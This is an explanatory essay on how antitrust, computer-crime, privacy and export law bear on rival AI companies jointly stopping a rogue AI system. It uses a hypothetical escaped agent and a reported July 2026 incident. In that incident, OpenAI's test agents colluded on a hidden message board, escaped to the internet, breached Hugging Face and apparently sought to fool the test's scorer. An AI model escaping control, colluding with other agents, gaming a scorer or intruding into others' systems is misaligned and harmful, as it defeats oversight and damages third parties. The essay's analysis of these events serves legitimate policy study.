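# Antitrust and other legal barriers to joint defence by rival AI companies against a rogue system

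## What would rival AI companies have to do together to stop a rogue system, and which laws would that touch?

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, prohibits rival companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and dominant companies from abusing their power. It rests on the assumption that customers do best when each company decides alone what to make, when to sell it and to whom. That assumption holds less well when companies face a danger that none of them can handle alone.

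A rogue AI system is one that acts outside the control of those responsible for it and causes or threatens serious harm. Stopping one would probably fall to the cloud companies that rent out computers and to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. These companies compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that six large ones (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange some safety information through an association, the Frontier Model Forum, but that SpaceXAI and the startups are not members. The article, by people who have drafted legislation on the subject, argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers do not cooperate more, though it acknowledges that commercial pressure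 and personal rivalries may also play a part.

A joint response would also touch laws other than antitrust, because the same acts can involve customers' private data, other people's computers, and technology that a company may not send abroad without a licence.

### Who holds what

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough compute (chips and data-centre capacity) can run the model. Frontier developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can monitor and filter requests and close accounts. A developer loses these controls once a copy runs elsewhere. Just Security makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and it would also apply to a copy that escaped.

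The developer would still know the model better than anyone, including how it behaves when something blocks it, which tricks it picked up in training and what its traffic looks like. A cloud company with a copy on its servers would see only an account, a bill, some network addresses and a busy machine, much like thousands of other customers' machines. But the cloud company could switch the machine off, which the developer could not.

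Companies already face a milder version of this problem with distillation, where someone trains a new model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the information needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has listed what companies could usefully compare: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts (users' requests turned into codes that two companies can match without showing each other the text). Most of this information would be just as useful in searching for an escaped agent.

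Rival developers hold many of the remaining resources for stopping a rogue system. The system's maker has reason to suspect every model it trained in the same way, so a rival may have a model that is better at finding the system than any the maker still trusts. Rivals also own or rent many chips and employ many of the people who know how to work on such systems.

### An imagined emergency in six steps

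Suppose developer A is testing an agent, an AI model that uses software and works through long tasks without a person approving each step. The agent escapes its test environment with a copy of its own weights. It uses stolen credentials to rent servers at several cloud companies, on customers' accounts and without their knowledge, and starts more copies there. A can shut down the original but not the copies. Rivals B and C offer to help, and so does one of the cloud companies. No government has yet ordered anyone to act.

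Between them they could take six steps:

1. They exchange warning signs and account data. A describes how the agent behaves and which credentials it took. The others search their own records for the same credentials, addresses and patterns, and tell the group what they find. Without this exchange nobody knows how many copies exist or where. B and C may hold useful records even if they host no copies, because a copy could open accounts with them to use their models.

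2. B lends A an unreleased model, or staff, or both. If the agent is good at finding security holes, the defenders want a model at least as good, and the best one at that moment may be a product that B has not yet put on sale. B could keep the weights at home and let A's engineers use the model over a network, or it could hand the weights over, a far riskier loan.

3. They pool compute. Somebody has to search very large logs, look for the flaws that the copies are exploiting and test the repairs, all faster than the copies move. B and C have already promised most of their chips to customers and to their own training runs, so help of this kind means taking capacity away from something else.

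4. They jointly refuse service to a host or a customer. One hosting company may ignore every warning, or one customer may keep restarting the copies. If a single provider cuts that party off, it moves its business to the next one. A refusal works only when enough providers join it, and lawyers call an agreement of this kind a group boycott.

5. They jointly halt a kind of training or release. The fault that let the agent loose may lie in a training method that B and C use too. Each of them might stop using it if the others did, and carry on otherwise for fear of losing ground. Holland & Knight, a law firm, has studied such "pacing agreements" since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development. It warns that a court could treat one as an output restraint, which is an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or release less.

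6. They enter other people's machines to disable copies. The owner of an infected server may be asleep, unreachable or unwilling. B's engineers could get in, perhaps through the same hole that the agent used, and delete the copy. In the other five steps the companies deal only with their own records, products, machines and customers. Here they act on a stranger's property.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

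In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off the safeguards included in its customers' versions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet from July 8 through flaws in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages that OpenAI ran inside its research network, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The customer content they reached consisted of five datasets, according to the account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

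The best count of the agents comes from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, whose staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board inside Artifactory and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents fit the definition of a rogue system for several days, though the harm was modest compared with what people usually fear from one.

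Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement and states that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data, unaware that its own agents were responsible. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. On July 20 OpenAI's engineers found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside storage service, and they called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found both the storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. This largely confirmed that the intruder was OpenAI's, and OpenAI went public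 on July 21.

Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source nine days after the first break-in and one day after OpenAI's own alert, through a single exchange of a few credentials, a server name and an account name. This is the best evidence the case offers for step 1. Hugging Face had the server name in its files, and its chief executive later said it had suspected a frontier lab, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026), but the match still required both companies' records.

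OpenAI's own statements and the investigators' account record these exchanges:

| Date (2026) | From | To | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI | JFrog, the maker of Artifactory | A flaw that agents had exploited in June |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | The public and law enforcement | News of an attack by unknown AI agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Credentials from the agents' stored files |
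| July 20 | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The matching credentials, server name and storage account |
| By July 21 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | A place in its trusted access program for cyber defence |
| By July 28 | OpenAI | Owners of other services | Notices that agents had used exposed accounts |
| July 29 to August 16 | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Over a thousand transcripts of agents at work |

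No rival developer appears among them. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and worked with the other service providers whose systems the agents had used, but its account of the response names no competitor. Other AI executives had to ask for details in public. Fortune (2026) reported that as late as July 24 neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether antitrust law would have stopped rivals from helping, because their help wasn't needed.

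OpenAI could do without them because the models ran in its own test environment. It ended the danger by stopping its own evaluation, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. But it did not find and shut down one last version of the same model family until July 29, nine days after it had understood what had happened. A copy on a stranger's server would have been much harder to find. No one needed to break into anything to clean up (step 6), because Hugging Face and OpenAI each rebuilt their own servers.

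Hugging Face's response to an intrusion gave a small preview of step 2. Its engineers first tried to analyse the intruder's log of more than 17,000 actions with commercial frontier models. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack code, and a filter cannot tell an investigator from an attacker. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. OpenAI's offer of trusted access, described in OpenAI (2026), came after Hugging Face had contained the attack. That offer was also from a developer to its victim, which is easier to make than a loan between two companies that sell the same product.

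Wijk and colleagues estimate that their analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free along with unusually high usage limits. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They had also agreed that OpenAI could strike non-public information from what they published, and OpenAI allowed them to print only thirty verbatim snippets of the models' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. METR does not compete with OpenAI, but developers B and C would compete with A, so A's lawyers would presumably place tighter limits on them.

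OpenAI never got as far as deciding whether to share its earliest warnings. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same kind of activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the first security incident, on July 5, did not recognize what these signs meant. A law that lets companies warn one another would do little when a company has not yet understood its own warning signs.

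### The laws involved

Under antitrust law, the question is whether the companies have agreed to restrain trade; courts condemn some agreements outright and weigh the effects of others. Computer-crime law forbids entering or damaging computers without permission. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Schneier asked in August why prosecutors had not used it against OpenAI. A rescuer who took step 6 would also have to consider the Act. Privacy and contract law limit what a company may do with its customers' records and hold it to its service agreements. Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

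Export controls let the government decide who abroad may receive sensitive technology, and they can also apply to sharing it with a foreign engineer working inside the country. They already apply to AI. The American government placed two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, under export controls for 18 days, according to Just Security. Secrecy rules protect the government's classified information and the companies' trade secrets.

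Each entry below names the feature of the step that brings the law in, and a dash stands where none is obvious.

| Step | Antitrust | Computer crime | Privacy and contract | Negligence | Export control | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange warning signs and account data | Rivals swap facts about customers and unreleased products | — | Customers' records leave the company that holds them | A false alarm hurts an innocent customer | Technical details reach foreign companies or staff | Warnings draw on trade secrets or classified intelligence |
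| 2. Lend an unreleased model or staff | Rivals work together on their newest products | The lent model probes systems without the owners' consent | Licence terms; data that the borrower feeds into the model | The lent model does damage | Weights or know-how reach a foreign national | The lender exposes trade secrets |
| 3. Pool compute | Rivals share out a scarce resource | — | Promises of capacity to paying customers | Displaced customers lose service | Foreign companies gain the use of advanced chips | Shared machines hold confidential work |
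| 4. Jointly refuse service | Group boycott | — | Service agreements with the party cut off | The companies cut off the wrong party | — | The evidence against that party is secret |
| 5. Jointly halt training or release | Output restraint | — | Delivery promises to customers | — | — | Rivals open confidential plans to check on one another |
| 6. Enter other people's machines | Rivals agree on whose machines to enter | Entry and deletion without the owner's consent | The owner's private files come into view | Damage to the owner's systems | Intrusion tools cross a border | The entry relies on secret software flaws |

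## When does American antitrust law forbid competitors to act together against a danger?

In the United States, the main law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which declares illegal "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts don't apply the section literally, because any contract restrains the people who sign it. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the section "cannot mean what it says". Congress left judges to decide which restraints are unreasonable, and they have settled on a few tests. Whether rivals could lawfully join forces against a rogue system depends largely on which test a judge would apply.

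### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone. If developer B learns that A's agent escaped because of a faulty training method, and B stops using the method, Section 1 does not cover that decision, even if B's customers are disappointed. The same goes for C, even if C stops a day later because it saw B stop. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts do not infer an agreement merely because a few large companies watch one another and act alike. Felstead is a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk and favours clearer legal protection for safety cooperation.

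It takes very little to form an agreement, though. The Justice Department's manual, which Felstead quotes, describes an agreement as an understanding or "meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors, so a phone call between two heads of security could be enough. Prosecutors need not show that anyone carried out the agreement, because the agreement itself is the offence.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead reads a bare decision to stop competing as unilateral and therefore outside Section 1. Assisting the rival is different, because the rival presumably has to consent, and OpenAI says in the charter that it will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements".

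Companies also cannot avoid Section 1 by acting through an association. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* in a lawsuit against egg producers, the Department of Justice repeated the Supreme Court's warning that members of trade associations "often have economic incentives to restrain competition". Courts routinely treat an association's rules as agreements among its members. The Frontier Model Forum gives its six members a place to meet and some agreed procedures, but membership does not protect their decisions there from Section 1.

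### Three ways of judging an agreement

Under the per se rule, courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts have seen enough of these agreements to presume that they do harm without studying each industry. A defendant cannot argue that its prices were fair or its motives good.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which is narrower than its name suggests. The judge asks whether the agreement promotes competition or suppresses it, and disregards other arguments in its favour. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) the Supreme Court set out how the burden of proof moves:

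1. The plaintiff proves that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The defendant then has to show a benefit to competition, such as a new product or a better one.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have had the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

The first stage is expensive because it usually requires economists to define a market and measure the harm. When anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see the harm to competition, courts sometimes shorten this stage to a "quick look" and ask the defendant for its justification straight away.

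The doctrine of ancillary restraints helps a judge decide between the two rules. It goes back to a 1711 English case, *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, in which the seller of a bakery had promised the buyer not to compete for a limited time in the area the bakery served. The court enforced the promise. A buyer will pay little for a bakery if the old baker can open another one across the street, so the limit on competition made the sale possible. In 1898 William Howard Taft, then a judge and later president, used the same idea to separate limits that serve a larger lawful deal from deals whose whole purpose is the limit, which lawyers call naked restraints.

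College football is a modern example. Teams have to agree on the size of the field and the number of players, or there is no game to sell. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) the Supreme Court therefore declined to apply the per se rule to a plan that restricted how many games could appear on television, although the plan plainly reduced output. The NCAA, the college sports association behind the plan, still lost under the rule of reason, so avoiding the per se rule only gives a defendant a chance to justify its conduct.

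### Why public safety failed as a defence in 1978

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics, as amended in 1964, forbade members to give a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. The Justice Department sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that price competition would endanger the public by pushing engineers into cheap, hasty work on projects such as bridges and factories.

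The trial judge never examined whether that was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that he did not need to. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, called the Society's defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition makes goods better and safer as well as cheaper, and that a defendant could not ask a judge to reconsider that decision for one industry. He added that badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

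This is awkward for AI companies because the most common argument for a joint slowdown has the same structure as the engineers' argument about bridges. Each developer says that it would be more careful if it were not afraid of falling behind, so competition makes the product dangerous and everyone should compete less.

### What the decision leaves open

The Court's ruling leaves room for safety in individual decisions. A customer may prefer a careful engineer to a cheap one, and an engineer may refuse to quote a price until he understands the job, since neither decision involves an agreement. In a footnote, Stevens also noted that courts had upheld safety-related limits on the marketing of a product if they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability. A seller controlling how its own product reaches the public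 is quite different from rivals agreeing with one another, but the footnote means that safety can be the lawful main purpose to which a limit is ancillary.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, would have left open whether the rule of reason could ever take account of benefits other than competition when a profession regulates itself. He voted against the Society because its rule was far too broad. It stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even after giving all of them complete information about the project. Later courts have followed the majority. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about what colleges may offer their athletes, a unanimous Court again told defendants who want special treatment for their industry to take the request to Congress.

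Antitrust specialists disagree about how much this matters for AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of specialists on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another replied that the engineers' case "arguably" precluded letting safety benefits offset harm to competition, and feared that allowing this would lead to similar exceptions for other social goals. Most opposed an exemption but would have welcomed guidance from the agencies.

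A cleverer defence is to argue that a catastrophe reduces output. A rogue system that occupies servers and corrupts software leaves the market with less to sell and perhaps with fewer sellers. If companies give up a few days' sales to prevent months of outages, they increase output over the year, and a judge can count that in their favour without weighing safety against competition. The football case lends this argument some support, because the Court accepted there that a limit on competition can be necessary for there to be a product to sell.

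But the engineers had an economic argument too. Their written defence claimed that price bidding would raise the total cost of construction, since a poorly paid engineer designs wasteful structures. This argument failed because the saving was supposed to come from customers being unable to compare prices. The output argument therefore looks sound when the companies prevent the harm directly, for instance by finding copies of the agent and repairing the flaws it uses, but much weaker when they prevent it by ceasing to compete. Companies that succeed in preventing a disaster will also have to persuade a court years later that it would otherwise have happened.

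### Exchanging information

Rivals who only exchange information do not break the per se rule. Courts instead look at what they exchanged and how it affected the market. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes that accounted for about 90 per cent of shipments from plants in the southeastern states told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged a particular customer. The Supreme Court condemned the practice because it stabilised prices. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court explained that exchanges of data can also make markets work better, so they are not automatically illegal.

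Current prices for named customers are among the most harmful information competitors can share. For AI developers, spare capacity, training plans and release dates probably come close, since a company that knows its rivals will launch nothing before spring is under less pressure to compete. Sharing the IP address from which a stolen account logs in does not reduce that pressure.

### Group boycotts

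The leading case on joint refusals to deal is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About a hundred office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest ran a cooperative that bought and stored goods for them. In 1978 they expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific argued that this was a boycott and unlawful per se, and an appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed and clarified when a boycott is unlawful per se.

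The boycotts the Supreme Court had condemned outright were mostly attempts by companies to disadvantage competitors. They often cut the victim off from something it needed to compete, the companies behind them frequently dominated the market, and there was generally no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A boycott need not have all of these features to be unlawful per se. Pacific had proved none of them, so the rule of reason applied.

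The Court also held that the lack of a hearing was irrelevant, because the legality of a boycott under antitrust law does not depend on fair procedure, even if the boycott is unlawful per se. That would matter in an emergency, when there is no time to hear the other side.

Good motives are a less reliable protection. According to the law review note *A Market Power Test for Noncommercial Boycotts*, critics have argued that boycotts for social or political ends should be exempt or at least judged under the rule of reason, and a federal appeals court exempted a politically motivated boycott in *Missouri v. NOW*. But the participants in such boycotts usually don't compete with their target, as cloud companies that cut off a smaller host do. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court applied the per se rule to lawyers who refused to take poor defendants' cases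 until the city raised their fees, even though the lawyers said that better pay would mean better representation.

### Safety standards as a weapon

One member of the Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed an exemption because of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Two Supreme Court cases illustrate this concern.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a code that required boilers to have a device to stop the fuel when the water ran low. According to ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), Hydrolevel, a newcomer to the market for these devices, won a major customer from the leading maker, McDonnell & Miller, in 1971. An officer of McDonnell & Miller sat on the committee that interpreted the code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman prepared an answer suggesting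 that a device like Hydrolevel's, which waited a moment before cutting the fuel, was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the answer to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable because the committee's volunteers had appeared to speak for it. An AI association could likewise be liable for a safety warning that one member slanted against another.

The second case, *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), is closer to the AI debate because the danger may have been real. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that carries electric wires through buildings, faced new competition from plastic, and a proposal to approve plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code was about to come to a vote. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the fire-safety association that wrote the code, paid more than $100,000 for their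 membership and expenses, and directed their votes by walkie-talkie. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

There was scientific reason to worry that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a fire, and the jury found that Allied Tube had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed the conduit was unsafe. The jury also found that the company had broken none of the association's rules. It still awarded the plastic maker $3.8 million, which the law then triples. The Supreme Court considered only the company's claim to immunity, and rejected it. The Court said antitrust law allows rivals to set standards together on the understanding that they do so impartially, with safeguards against bias from members who stand to gain. It added in a footnote that joint efforts to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be.

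### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring civil cases. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it mostly reserves that for fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing markets. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million and an individual up to ten years in prison. Public-spirited bodies have no immunity, and prosecutors won convictions of the American Medical Association and the Medical Society of the District of Columbia for restraining trade in Washington, in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1943. The Commission's own statute bans "unfair methods of competition", and it has used that ban against companies that invited a rival to collude and got no answer.

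State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a federal decision not to bring a case does not bind them. Nor does it bind private plaintiffs, who bring most antitrust suits, including the one filed in 2026 over an alleged slowdown in AI. Companies therefore still risk being sued even if federal officials informally assure them that they won't bring a case.

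A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its loss plus its lawyers' fees. Ventures that register with the government under a separate statute can limit the damages to the actual loss. The defendants are also jointly liable. If A, B and C make an unlawful agreement that costs their customers $100 million, the customers can collect the full $300 million from B alone, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) B cannot make A and C pay their share. A company that helps in another company's emergency could therefore have to pay the entire judgment.

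Plaintiffs must show that their loss came from reduced competition, which rules out many complaints. Lawsuits are also slow. Pacific Stationery lost its membership in 1978, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1985. The plastic conduit vote took place in 1980, and the Court ruled in 1988. A suit is therefore unlikely to stop a joint defence in progress unless a court issues an urgent injunction. The threat of a suit has its effect earlier, when a lawyer has to advise whether to join.

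### The five steps in order of risk

The first five steps of the imagined emergency happen to be in order of increasing antitrust risk. The sixth, breaking into other people's computers, falls mainly under computer-crime law.

| Step | Test a court would probably apply | Likeliest plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange warning signs and account data | Rule of reason | A customer that lost its account after a false alarm |
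| 2. Lend an unreleased model or staff | Rule of reason | A smaller developer that nobody offered a loan |
| 3. Pool compute | Rule of reason | A customer whose reserved capacity disappeared |
| 4. Jointly refuse service | Rule of reason, or per se if dominant companies cut off a competitor | The party cut off |
| 5. Jointly halt training or release | Disputed | Customers who waited longer or paid more; state attorneys general |

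**Step 1.** Technical warnings are the safest thing to share because their benefit does not depend on anyone competing less. A tells B and C which credentials the agent stole, they search their logs, and all three go on selling the same products at the same prices. A plaintiff would struggle at the first stage of the rule of reason because there would be no harm to competition to show. Account data needs more care, since a list of suspicious accounts also reveals some of a company's customers to its rivals. The companies can share only accounts that match a known warning sign, and only among their security staff. Each company also needs to decide for itself how to respond to the warnings. An agreement that they will all close the same account falls under step 4.

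**Step 2.** The loan makes available a product that would otherwise have gone unused, so it is hard to call the loan a restraint. The risk is that A's engineers would learn how good B's next model is and perhaps when it will go on sale, while B would learn what A cannot manage by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. B would probably insist that A not use the loan to build a copy or hire the engineers who came with it. Those promises resemble the baker's, and a court should accept them if they last no longer than the loan requires, but it should not accept a promise by A to delay its own product.

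**Step 3.** The stationers' cooperative is a good precedent for pooling compute. The Court thought that sharing purchasing and warehouses gave small shops economies of scale and made the market more competitive. Pooling compute is slightly riskier legally than borrowing a model, because the companies are agreeing to use capacity that they would otherwise have sold. It should still be lawful if it lasts only a few days and the purpose requires the capacity. It would become a problem if the companies also agreed which customers to drop first or what to charge for the remaining chips, because dividing customers and fixing prices are both unlawful per se. Each company would be wise to decide alone how much capacity it can spare and which customers to cut back.

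In step 4, the companies intend to harm another business. Suppose the largest cloud companies and the main developers all refuse to deal with a small hosting company that keeps ignoring warnings. The host competes with some of them and may not survive without them, and together they dominate the market. These facts meet most of the criteria for a boycott that is unlawful per se. The remaining criterion is the lack of a plausible argument that the refusal makes the market work better. The companies do have such an argument, because the host's customers include an agent that is stealing capacity from other companies' customers. The argument is stronger if the refusal ends when the host cleans its machines, and if nobody uses the refusal to take over the host's customers.

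Each provider could instead read the shared warnings and enforce its own terms of service. That is much safer legally, and in a clear case most providers would probably reach the same decision. It fails in unclear cases, where a provider hesitates to cut off a paying customer who could move to a rival that hasn't yet decided.

A joint halt carries the greatest antitrust risk because the companies would agree to produce less. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court described agreements between competitors to limit output as ordinarily unlawful per se. A promise not to train or release a certain kind of model fits that description on its face. The law is no more lenient toward agreements to hold back a technology than toward agreements to hold back goods. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution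 controls.

On the harsher reading, the halt is a naked restraint and the inquiry ends there. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save it once a court has classified it that way. Felstead adds that the features that make a halt work are also evidence against it. The companies need definite commitments, notice of one another's failures, some means of checking and a penalty for cheating, all of which are strong proof of an agreement. Their reason for needing an agreement also counts against them, because saying that each would stop if the others did, but not otherwise, amounts to saying that competition is the danger.

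The more lenient reading treats the halt as ancillary to joint safety work. A, B and C set up a project to find out why the training method produced an agent that escaped, and none of them uses the method while the project runs. The halt must then be reasonably necessary to the project. The stronger argument that it is necessary is that nobody would join without it. A has to show its rivals exactly how its training went wrong, and B and C have to take their best people off other work. None of them will do so if a partner can use the time and the disclosures to get ahead. Like the reasoning behind the baker's promise, this justifies a halt that covers one method and ends with the investigation, but not a general slowdown. The more obvious argument, that another agent might otherwise escape, is an appeal to public safety of the kind the Court rejected in the engineers' case.

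A court might not apply the per se rule even without such a project. Judges sometimes decline to apply it to arrangements they have little experience of, and nobody has tried a case like this one. Felstead also thinks that frontier AI may differ in kind from bridges, because the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any sale. Under current case law, though, a court would more likely than not apply the per se rule to a broad halt. The companies have a real chance of avoiding it only if the halt is short, narrow and attached to work they are visibly doing together.

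Felstead reaches a similar conclusion in ranking the legal risk of different versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, two researchers who proposed that developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself, but considerable if the developers sign a contract with one another. It is more defensible for each to sign separately with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when any model failed. However, one company's failure would still stop another company's sales, and a court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the developers.

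A halt required by statute would raise no antitrust problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The companies may also lobby for such a statute together, because joint petitions to the government are generally immune from antitrust claims. But they could not start the halt among themselves while they waited for an answer. The steel companies argued that packing the vote was immune because they did it to influence the many local governments that adopt the electrical code as law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would also let competitors fix a price whenever they meant to propose it to a regulator.

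## What protection do existing statutes and agency procedures already give?

Congress has passed two statutes that protect certain kinds of cooperation between competitors. These help against every plaintiff because they bind judges. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also publish statements and answer questions about what they would challenge, which lowers the risk that the agencies will sue but does little to prevent suits by others. Parts of these tools fit the first three steps of the imagined emergency well, although none was designed for a rogue AI system.

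### Registering a joint project

In the early 1980s American manufacturers complained that fear of triple damages kept them from pooling research the way their Japanese rivals did. Congress responded in 1984 with a law on joint research, which it extended to joint production in 1993 and to standard-setting organisations in 2004. As amended by the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, the law defines a joint venture as "any group of activities" that two or more persons undertake for one of the listed purposes. These include experiments, testing, production, the exchange of research information and the systematic study of "phenomena or observable facts". Joint work by competitors to find out why an agent escaped and how its copies hide would easily fit this definition.

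Judges must apply the rule of reason to such a venture under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The members need a contract for this, but they have to file a notice only if they also want to limit the damages they could owe.

One member sends the notice to the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days after the members sign a written agreement. The notice names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a short announcement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after 30 days if the agencies publish nothing. Officials don't approve or reject the project, and the rest of the filing stays confidential.

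This timetable suits an emergency because the limit depends on when the plaintiff sues. It applies to any claim that arises from conduct described in the notice, provided the plaintiff sues after the notice takes effect. On a natural reading, A, B and C could sign a two-page agreement on the first night, start work and send the notice the next morning, and only a plaintiff who sued within about a month could still ask for triple damages.

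Just Security expects the notice procedure to be of little use to AI companies because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research. This objection is fair when two researchers at different companies want to compare something odd they have both seen, but it is less persuasive in an emergency when the companies' lawyers are already in contact.

The Act's main weakness is its list of exclusions. Excluded conduct isn't unlawful for that reason, but the companies lose the Act's protection for it and fall back on ordinary antitrust law. The exclusions affect the six steps quite differently:

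- Rivals may exchange technical findings about the agent (step 1). They may exchange information about sales, marketing or distribution only if the venture reasonably requires it. A list of accounts that match the agent's stolen credentials should pass, and a full customer list should not.
- A loan of a model or staff for testing and analysis (step 2) fits the definition well.
- Pooled compute (step 3) fits if the companies use it for research. Congress excluded the use of existing facilities to produce a product or service, unless the work involves a new product or technology. Companies that used their existing data centres to run a clean-up service for infected hosts would have to argue that the service was new.
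- A joint refusal to serve someone (step 4) is outside the Act, because it restricts what members provide to customers.
- A joint halt to releases (step 5) is also outside, because it restricts members' production beyond the venture.

Nothing in the Act helps with entering other people's machines.

An agreement to halt training is more likely to keep the Act's protection than an agreement to halt releases. The Act excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is "reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of proprietary information" that a member has contributed. What A discloses about its failed training is such information. An agreement among the three to stop using the same training method while they investigated it might therefore keep the Act's protection, if a court treated training as research rather than production. But the exception exists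 to protect the contributor's secrets, so companies could not use it for a halt whose real purpose is public safety, or extend it to developers who had not joined a project.

One of the specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with AI safety under current law. In 2004 Congress protected such organisations, but only if they work openly, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. Those procedures are unsuited to responding to an attack in progress. Companies still face triple damages if they help set a standard that breaks antitrust law and stand to profit from it. In the boiler case, the 2004 amendment could have helped the engineering society but not McDonnell & Miller.

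### What registration is worth in dollars

Suppose a court finds that the joint investigation by A, B and C restrained trade unreasonably and that their customers lost $100 million as a result. Judgment comes five years after the injury. Suppose also that interest runs at 4 per cent a year without compounding, and that the court sets a reasonable fee for the customers' lawyers at $10 million. (The interest rate and the fee are invented for the example. The research act uses the rate that applies to federal court judgments, which follows Treasury yields.)

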